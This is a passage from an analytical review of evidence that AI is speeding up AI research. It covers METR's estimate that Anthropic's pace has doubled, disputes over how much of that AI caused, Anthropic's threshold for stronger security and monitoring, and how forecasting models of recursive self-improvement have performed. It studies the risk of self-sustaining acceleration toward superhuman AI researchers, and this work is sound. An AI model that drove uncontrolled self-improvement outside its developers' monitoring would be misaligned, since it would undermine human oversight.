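| 6 | 162.0 | 163.4 | −1.4 |
| 9 | 168.0 | 167.6 | 0.4 |
| 12 | 174.0 | 171.8 | 2.2 |
| 18 | 186.0 | 180.2 | 5.8 |
| 24 | 198.0 | 188.6 | 9.4 |

In the first year, the two histories never differ by much more than two points, which is about as much as two versions of one model might differ. A straight line fitted to the first five scores in the third column would have a slope of 1.9 points a month and account for 98% of the variation, but the laboratory's underlying pace was never above 1.4 points a month. By month 24, the line would be seven points too high.

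The real chart has more models than this, and they count against the simplest version of the objection. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the public models alone could support a jump at Mythos with no other change of pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out. A jump combined with a moderate speed-up is harder to rule out. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and finds that a later slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits quite well. The figure is 1.69 if the new slope begins ten weeks after the first Mythos model, to allow time for that model to affect research.

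METR says it is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. That would seem to rule out Ord's step, but dprkay points out that METR's statement may apply only to the growth rate. A single model could still be unusually large for its date without a lasting change in that rate.

In the redrawn chart, Anthropic's models outside the Mythos family have improved by about 35 points a year since the break, and the Mythos models by 27 to 29. The two rates can't both last, because the smaller, weaker models would soon overtake the Mythos models. dprkay suspects that the smaller models are catching up partly by learning from Mythos's outputs. If so, some of the recent speed-up comes from AI improving AI, but that part will end when the gap closes.

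Rodriguez reports the main reply to Ord, from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. Shlegeris argues that the scores are only the part of the analysis that Anthropic did not redact, and not METR's chief reason for its conclusion. METR does say that the redacted evidence made it take the doubled pace more seriously. This is a good reason not to replace METR's estimate with Ord's, but outsiders would have to accept METR's conclusion on evidence they cannot examine. On the public evidence alone, any estimate from about 1.4 to 2 is reasonable.

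### A speed-up that arrived late

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist accepts that the slope is steeper but attributes it to an older cause. Separating the ECI by company shows that the 2024 break found by Epoch AI occurred in OpenAI's models, which began to improve about twice as fast when the company introduced reasoning models. Because OpenAI led the field at the time, the whole frontier seemed to accelerate. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but their slope roughly doubled in late 2025. This later change is visible in ordinary ECI scores, without any internal data.

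Each company has therefore sped up once, by about the same factor. If AI assistance had caused a new acceleration on top of the one from reasoning models, the frontier should now be moving about four times as fast as before 2024, but it is not. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's speedup should not be the same event as OpenAI's, a year later.

METR's figures are consistent with this. When it included models from all developers, the acceleration since October 2025 fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier results may have understated its progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, checked the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced that Anthropic had sped up. His check doesn't address nostalgebraist's question of why progress accelerated.

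The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If the cause is catching up on reasoning, which is a one-time change, Anthropic's slope should now stay roughly constant and OpenAI's trend should not break again. If the cause is AI assistance, Anthropic's slope should keep rising as Claude takes over more of the work, and OpenAI's trend should break a second time as its own agents improve.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

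METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this figure substantially uncertain. On the simplest reading, if the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without the extra help from AI. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since.

The other possible causes include a burst of hiring, a large new source of data and a research breakthrough. Rodriguez explains that any of these could have started the acceleration, but METR did not think they could account for how long it has lasted. The timing also suggests that AI is the cause, since the slope changed at about the time Claude became able to write code alone for hours. By Anthropic's own count, the share of its research work that Claude did from start to finish, under human supervision, rose from almost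 none early in 2026 to about a quarter by August.

Anthropic's researchers do not all agree on the cause. Of the 11 whom METR quotes, one ranked hiring first, another placed it in the top two, and a third favoured a cause other than AI that Anthropic redacted.

Tadepalli accepts that progress has accelerated but disputes the 80%. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

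labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

Tadepalli argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to buy more computing power for research so that they could test their extra ideas. If research labour and computing power are both now twice what the old trend would have given, the pace of progress doubles. The extra labour alone would have raised the pace to only 1.46 times its old level, so it accounts for less than half of the gain. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below 50%.

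This does not contradict METR's statement about compute, which was about training runs, not experiments. The dispute is partly about how to count gains from extra compute, since AI may be the reason the compute was worth buying. For self-sustaining acceleration, though, Tadepalli's way of counting is the right one, because a gain that depends on buying more machines isn't self-sustaining.

### Surveys and lines of code

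Staff reports imply a much larger effect than the benchmark scores do. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same factor.

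Greenblatt's formula gives a rough way to compare such reports with the measured pace. The table assumes that research compute stayed on its old trend and that each reported gain is a true gain in labour.

| Reported gain | Size | Implied pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Technical workers surveyed by METR, March 2026 | 2× | 1.5× |
| Anthropic staff on Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | 4× | 2.1× |
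| Code merged per Anthropic engineer, spring 2026 | 8× | 3.1× |
| Anthropic staff polls, October 2026 | 12× | 3.9× |

Doubling the pace would require a 3.5-fold gain in labour. The later polls would therefore put progress well above METR's central estimate, unless the gains they report have not yet affected finished models. The implied figures are also slightly too high, because AI was already helping researchers during METR's earlier comparison period.

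METR (2026) surveyed technical workers about how much AI changed the value of their work. They estimated that AI multiplied it by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they predicted 2.5 for March 2027. There are good reasons to discount such estimates. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier research in which people overestimated how much AI had helped them. A first look at respondents' public work also suggested that the highest estimates were exaggerated.

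The fourfold figure for Mythos Preview met similar doubts. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, if the figure were right, Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI altogether in exchange for its technical staff doing everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The post judged this very unlikely. Staff who report a fourfold gain may be thinking only of tasks they hand to Claude, or counting work they would not otherwise have bothered to do.

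Counts of merged code do not depend on anyone's impressions, but they are a less direct measure of progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The amount was constant from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

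The timing of the changes is more informative than their size. Code output began to rise before the benchmark slope changed, as we would expect if AI assistance speeds up research. We would also expect this order if the company grew more productive for several reasons at once, so the timing only mildly supports METR's explanation.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic has committed to stronger security and closer monitoring of its AI development once AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In its August 2026 public risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic was less confident in this assessment than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, so they no longer registered further gains.

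A private version of the report was less definite. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it admitted that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also said the public report understated the acceleration overall.

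Anthropic has since said in its filing to go public that it has crossed the threshold. Rodriguez notes that the company based this partly on what it expects from its next models, and that it has said only that it is evaluating the implications.

Part of the confusion comes from two different ratios. METR's 1.9 is the ratio of Anthropic's current pace to its past pace, while the threshold is based on the ratio of the current pace to what it would be without AI. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, then progress is 2/1.2, or about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without the extra help. Any help that AI was already giving before October 2025 would raise this figure. The threshold is hard to apply because nobody can observe Anthropic doing the same research without Claude.

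### A doubled pace and self-sustaining acceleration

Even if METR is right about both the doubling and its cause, the feedback may be too weak to sustain itself. Burtsev's model showed that rapid progress alone is not enough evidence of amplification.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, judges the strength of the loop by dividing it into three links. A higher ECI increases research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort raises the ECI further.

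METR's findings strengthen the first link most, since a moderate rise in the ECI seems to have brought a large increase in useful labour. They support the second link less. If research needed labour and compute in nearly fixed proportions, extra labour would hardly have helped, so a doubling driven by labour rules out the strictest versions of the compute-bottleneck argument. But it doesn't show that labour can keep replacing compute after another tenfold or hundredfold increase, and Davidson always thought a later bottleneck was more plausible. If Tadepalli is right that research compute also rose, even the strictest versions are harder to dismiss.

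On the third link, Davidson thinks some recent progress came because improvements, particularly in reinforcement learning, were easier to find than expected. This modestly raises the estimate of how much capability a given amount of research produces. The estimate rises more for anyone who doubts that AI caused the speed-up, because the faster progress then needs another explanation. Davidson concludes that a self-sustaining loop is now more likely, but that the evidence is far from overwhelming and "could go either way".

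METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, compute or data would prevent further progress within 12 months, but it is not confident in that finding, and its understanding of these limits changed several times during the investigation. Some inputs are growing at rates that cannot last. From a chart OpenAI published, dprkay calculates that daily model use by a researcher at the 90th percentile of spending doubled between 10 July and 15 August 2026, to $7,500. Even if the real cost is a tenth of that price, only a few more doublings would be affordable.

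The coming year should help show whether the speed-up was a single change or the pace is still increasing. If it was a single change and the pace stays at twice the old one, the year will bring as much progress as two years used to. If the pace doubles again by the start of that year and holds, the year will bring as much as four used to. On an index that used to rise by 12 points a year, the two outcomes would differ by 24 points, far too much to mistake for the effect of one unusually big model. To show that the loop sustains itself, though, METR or Anthropic would also have to show that the extra progress did not depend on buying more compute, and Anthropic keeps the figures needed for that confidential.

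## How forecasting methods treat self-improvement, and how they have done

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, updated its predictions. Its most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress at least 1.7-fold by November. METR's figures for Anthropic imply a speed-up of that size, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues acknowledge in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). A forecast can miss in this way because capabilities were already growing faster than the forecaster thought, or because AI's own help added more than expected. How easily a forecaster can tell these causes apart depends on where the method accounts for self-improvement.

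### Extending a trend

The simplest forecasting method is to assume that a measured doubling time will hold. If time horizons double every 7 months, they grow about 11-fold in two years (3.4 doublings), so a one-hour horizon becomes 11 hours. If they double every 3.6 months, as METR now reports, they grow about 100-fold (6.7 doublings), and the same horizon becomes about two and a half working weeks. Using the midpoint, 5.3 months, gives 23-fold growth, less than a quarter of the growth at 3.6 months.

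This arithmetic has no term for self-improvement. The doubling time already includes any help that AI gave in building past models, and extending the line assumes that AI's contribution will keep growing as before. Choosing a curve that bends upward helps little, because Epoch AI found that several such curves fit the records almost equally well.

### Predicting scores from compute or other scores

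Capability scaling laws forecast from measurements other than the date. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues introduced observational scaling laws, which need no new training runs. The method takes a table of existing models' benchmark scores and finds the weighted combination of scores that best separates the models. This combined score accounts for about 80% of the variation in the table, so it can serve as a measure of general capability, much like the ECI. Within a family of similarly trained models, the forecaster relates the combined score to training compute, then fits an S-curve to predict the score on a particular benchmark from the combined score.

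Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, adapted the idea to leading models, whose training compute companies rarely publish. Using 38 models, they compared six ways of forecasting scores by fitting each to earlier models and checking it on later ones. Predicting scores directly from release date gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points. Predicting general capability from release date, and then the score from capability, cut this to 8.2 points. The error was 9.5 points when they instead measured capability by ratings from a website where people vote for the better of two answers. They used those ratings for their forecasts because nearly every leading model has one.

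This method assumes that ratings keep rising linearly over time and that a given rating corresponds to the same benchmark score in future models as in past ones. The first assumption includes AI's help with research only implicitly, as a doubling time does. The second can fail when developers train a model for one particular skill.

Scaling laws have a further problem with hard benchmarks, because small models score close to zero and leave no trend to extend. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, get around this by giving the models part of the answer. In one version the model sees the first part of a worked solution, and in another it sees the solution with some of the words hidden. In simplified form, their law is

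accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*β*₁*C* + *β*₂*H* + *β*₃))),

where *C* is the logarithm of training compute, *H* is the amount of help and the *β*s are fitted constants. The full law also allows for a floor and a ceiling. In this invented example, a tenfold increase in compute is worth as much as seeing another 20% of the solution.

| Training operations | No hint | 40% of the solution | 80% of the solution |
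|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 0.06% | 1.1% | 18% |
| 10^20 | 0.2% | 4.7% | 50% |
| 10^23 | 18% | 82% | 99% |

The two smaller models are hard to tell apart by their scores without hints. A forecaster can use their scores with hints to work out how much compute and hints each help, and then to calculate the 18% that the largest model scores without hints.

In a real test on school mathematics problems, van Adrichem and colleagues fitted the law to models trained with at most 10^20 operations and predicted the score of one trained with a thousand times more. They used a third kind of hint, in which a stronger model helps to choose each word. The model scored 25.9%. Their forecast was within 3 points of that, while an ordinary scaling law missed by 13. Across several model families and harder benchmarks, hints of the first two kinds helped reduce the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

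In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) replace the formula with a small neural network that forecasts other networks' task scores during training. They trained it on 144 runs, each tested on 66 tasks. It predicts the rest of a new run's task scores from those in the first fifth of the run and from the probabilities that the model being trained gives to about 256,000 individual words of test text. Its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for an S-curve based on average loss, even though the S-curve was given the true future loss. The network also gave a range for each forecast, and the ranges meant to contain 80% of the results contained 77.6%.

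This forecaster was itself produced by meta-learning, and it worked fairly well on model families it had not seen, including one that was not a pure transformer. The S-curve's error was about four times as large on those families as on familiar ones. But Hu and colleagues forecast the rest of a run already under way, not the next generation of models.

The hinted law has a different restriction, which is that it needs a family of models trained by the same recipe and differing only in size. A laboratory breaks this condition when its models improve the recipe. Hints also might not have revealed the abrupt move from memorising to learning that Kirsch and colleagues saw in meta-learning, where the networks switched methods rather than gradually getting better at one.

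### Writing the feedback down

Structural models try to represent the causes of progress, including AI's own contribution. The most detailed is the AI Futures Model, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes. Its feedback loop has five steps:

1. AI takes over part of a laboratory's coding, so researchers can set up experiments faster.
2. The supply of compute for experiments limits how much this helps.
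3. AI also improves in "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, so each experiment yields more.
4. The resulting research effort makes training more efficient, though each further gain takes more effort because ideas get harder to find.
5. Efficiency multiplied by training compute gives "effective compute", which determines how good the next AI is at coding and research taste.

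The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a company's whole coding staff. The second is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes human researchers obsolete as well. A later milestone is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which matches the best human experts at nearly every mental task.

After the second milestone, progress depends mainly on whether research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. Suppose each doubling of effective compute multiplies research taste by 2^*m* and the effort needed for the next gain by 2^*β*. With compute fixed, progress accelerates on taste alone if *m* is greater than *β*. If *m* is 0.8 and *β* is 0.6, each doubling of efficiency takes 13% less time than the last. With the values swapped, each takes 15% longer. This is the same threshold for feedback strength, applied to research taste. Outcomes in the simulations range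 from superintelligence within months to an intelligence explosion that dies down until more compute arrives.

The date of the first milestone depends heavily on more ordinary assumptions. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's director, shortened his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years of work to one. If the doubling time were constant, going from a one-hour horizon to three years (6,000 working hours) would take 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the old rate. Reaching one year (2,000 working hours) would take 11 doublings, or 44 months at the new rate. In the full model, where growth can accelerate, these changes and some new data moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028.

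How a model represents the feedback matters even more. The project's December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its April 2025 model did. The shift came partly from new evidence but mostly from a change in how the model represents AI's help with research, especially before full automation. Its makers say that data support only some of the settings and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

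METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) tests whether all this detail is necessary. Its model uses 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model at the time, and leaves out full coding automation and superhuman research taste. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is still late 2032. In METR's accompanying sensitivity analysis (2026), two settings moved the date far more than the others: how quickly software improvements get harder to find, and how quickly automation spreads as effective compute grows. The simple model therefore makes the source of disagreement easier to identify, but neither setting is easy to measure.

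### Asking people

Experts can include any feedback they have in mind when they make a forecast, but their forecasts rarely show how much they included. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a 2025 pilot study, asked about the feedback directly. Experts gave a median 20% chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress by 2029. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, gave 8%.

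Both groups thought the acceleration probably wouldn't happen, and a single outcome will be only weak evidence of which group judged better. A common scoring rule squares the difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The experts' median forecast will score 0.64 and the superforecasters' 0.85 if the acceleration happens, or 0.04 and 0.006 if it doesn't.

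The wording of a question can also affect a forecast more than the forecaster's knowledge does. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date for human-level AI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another.

### Where forecasts misjudged the trend

One large forecasting error arose because compute and algorithms both improved faster than the models assumed, and it had almost nothing to do with feedback from self-improvement. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra's report on "biological anchors" estimated how much compute human-level AI would need by comparison with the brain, and predicted that developers would have that much around 2050. A 2023 version by Tom Davidson added self-improvement, which moved the median only from 2053 to 2043. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges even 2043 to be on the late side, although self-improvement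 had barely begun to have an effect. With updated figures, Davidson's model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Short-range forecasts of benchmark scores have done better, though unevenly. Epoch AI scored a survey of forecasts about 2025, and the table compares the median answers with the results.

| Benchmark | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 88% | 81% |
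| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |

Pimpale and colleagues had forecast that the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified by the start of 2026. The published record was 81%, so their method was wrong by six points, almost the same amount as the survey. They had warned that their forecast might be too low, because it ignored the recent practice of letting models reason for longer. Their other forecast, 54%, was for a simple agent with strict limits on how long it could work, so it can't be checked against that record. The gap between the two forecasts reflects how much the program around a model matters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the simple agent and 62% with the best public one.

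Forecasts for 2026 were mostly too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored his own predictions and other people's. In August 2025 he had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. He had expected 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, but AI passed 50% a year early. Most forecasters expected an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and models reached it in April. Todd's forecast of six hours seemed on track.

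His explanation is that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old pace and the new one. He also read percentages too literally. On a steadily rising logarithmic curve, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can be much closer to a high one than it looks. After correcting both mistakes in late 2025, he forecast more accurately.

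Experts did no better on mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem was about 2054, but OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. When he scored different groups, he found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and it would have been fairly accurate to assume that what they expected within six months would take six to 18 months.

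*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is unusually easy to grade because it contains so many predictions with dates. In the scenario, AI automates AI research and reaches superintelligence during 2027. According to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), team members considered 2027 close to the single most likely year, but it was never their shared median, and Kokotajlo's median had already moved later by publication.

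Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. The AI 2027 scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score by then was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than the scenario predicted. Time horizons grew at the pace predicted by the model behind the scenario, but at only 66% of the pace shown on the published graph, which contained an error. At 65% of the predicted speed, the events the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July 2026 newer data had raised the figure to about 75%, and a later assessment that Todd cites gives 70 to 90%. This is a good record for such a specific scenario, though the team graded its own work.

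There is much less to check in Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits the company for making a prediction at all, but says it would have been better to also predict what would happen along the way.

### Where forecasts misjudged the feedback

*AI 2027* did worse on the quantity that matters most for self-improvement, the amount by which AI speeds up research. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo judged this speed-up to be behind schedule, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how large it was in early 2025. By November the same project judged it to be five months ahead. A benchmark score would rarely need such revisions. Nobody can observe the speed-up directly, so a forecaster may be unsure of its size at the start of the forecast as well as its future size.

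*METR Time Horizons* made a more revealing error early in 2026. It predicted that if horizons kept doubling every 3.5 months through 2027, models in early 2028 would handle tasks that take about six months, which would probably let companies do their internal research about twice as fast. The doubling time has held up almost exactly. But METR found that research at Anthropic was going about twice as fast more than a year sooner, when public models could handle tasks of at most 27 hours. Unreleased models are stronger, and part of the speedup has other causes. Even so, if METR is right, someone could have predicted the growth in time horizons well and still misjudged how much a given horizon speeds up research.

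Informed estimates from the spring were also low. Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain in productivity, but Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research put the true gain at around 1.6-fold. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that this would speed up AI progress about 1.2-fold, because research also needs compute. A 1.7-fold speed-up would require a 2.6-fold gain in labour under Greenblatt's formula for labour and compute, so either AI became far more useful over the summer or one of these figures is wrong.

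The forecast of less than 4% was therefore in line with what careful people thought, and how badly it failed depends on how much one trusts METR's central estimate. METR's range runs from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. If AI caused 80% of the increase, its own contribution would be a factor of about 1.2 at the low end, which would not be surprising, and about 2.1 at the high end. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that could narrow the range, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra, now at METR, asking for "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

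Tadepalli's point about compute makes it harder to tell how the forecasters erred. If Anthropic sped up largely because it bought more compute for experiments, they misjudged an input, and their view of the feedback may need little correction. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in their model but reached no strong conclusions.

They changed their forecasts anyway, and all of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. They tried several methods.

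| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight line through recent gains in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in AI's help with research per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in staff's reported productivity | Mid-2028 |

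The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these methods draw on METR's report or Anthropic's own figures, and an error in those would affect several rows at once. The first row also relies on simulated histories that the forecasters had considered very unlikely. Keeping only those histories makes sense if one of them resembles reality, but if the model leaves out something important, they may match the speed-up for the wrong reasons. Adding a second condition, that the speed-up was only 1.2-fold in May, gave a later date.

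The straight-line extrapolation of research taste assumes no further acceleration from automation, yet it still ends in 2027. This means much of the change in dates comes from the steeper recent trend, not from assuming that feedback will grow stronger. If that trend is a one-time jump, as Ord suspects, the dates will be too early even if the feedback loop is real.

Others changed their forecasts less in response to the same evidence. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and says that many people are making updates they should have made months ago. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will match top experts at nearly everything before 2028. Tadepalli objects to this step in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), arguing that METR studied only how fast AI research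 is going, so its report has no bearing on whether an AI that excels at AI research would quickly master fields where data are scarce. The objection is sound, and it applies to any forecast that treats progress in AI research as progress in general ability.

### How often technologies jump ahead

None of these methods handles sudden jumps well, so a forecaster might turn to history for a base rate. AI Impacts, a research group, examined 38 technological trends and reported in 2020 that ten events had each advanced a trend by more than a century of progress at its earlier rate. They included the first nuclear weapons and the *Great Eastern*, an 1858 steamship far larger than any before it. About a third of the trends contained at least one such jump. On average, jumps occurred once per thousand years of a trend's history, which implies about a 1% chance per decade for any one trend.

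This is probably too high for an ordinary technology, because AI Impacts chose many of the trends after someone suggested that they contained a jump. It could be too low for AI, because none of those technologies did the research that improved them. The survey is decent evidence against expecting a huge leap from any one new method, but it can't show how likely a leap becomes once AI does most of the research.

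The survey also measured something different from what METR reported. It counted only sudden jumps of at least ten years' worth of progress, whereas a laboratory that makes two years of progress in one ends that year only a year ahead of its old trend.

Ten years of progress is a very large jump in a field that moves as fast as AI. At the original doubling time of seven months, it multiplies the time horizon about 145,000-fold, taking a model from one-hour tasks to tasks of some 70 working years. A model that went from one hour to 100 hours overnight would be less than four years ahead of the trend, so AI Impacts would not have counted it.
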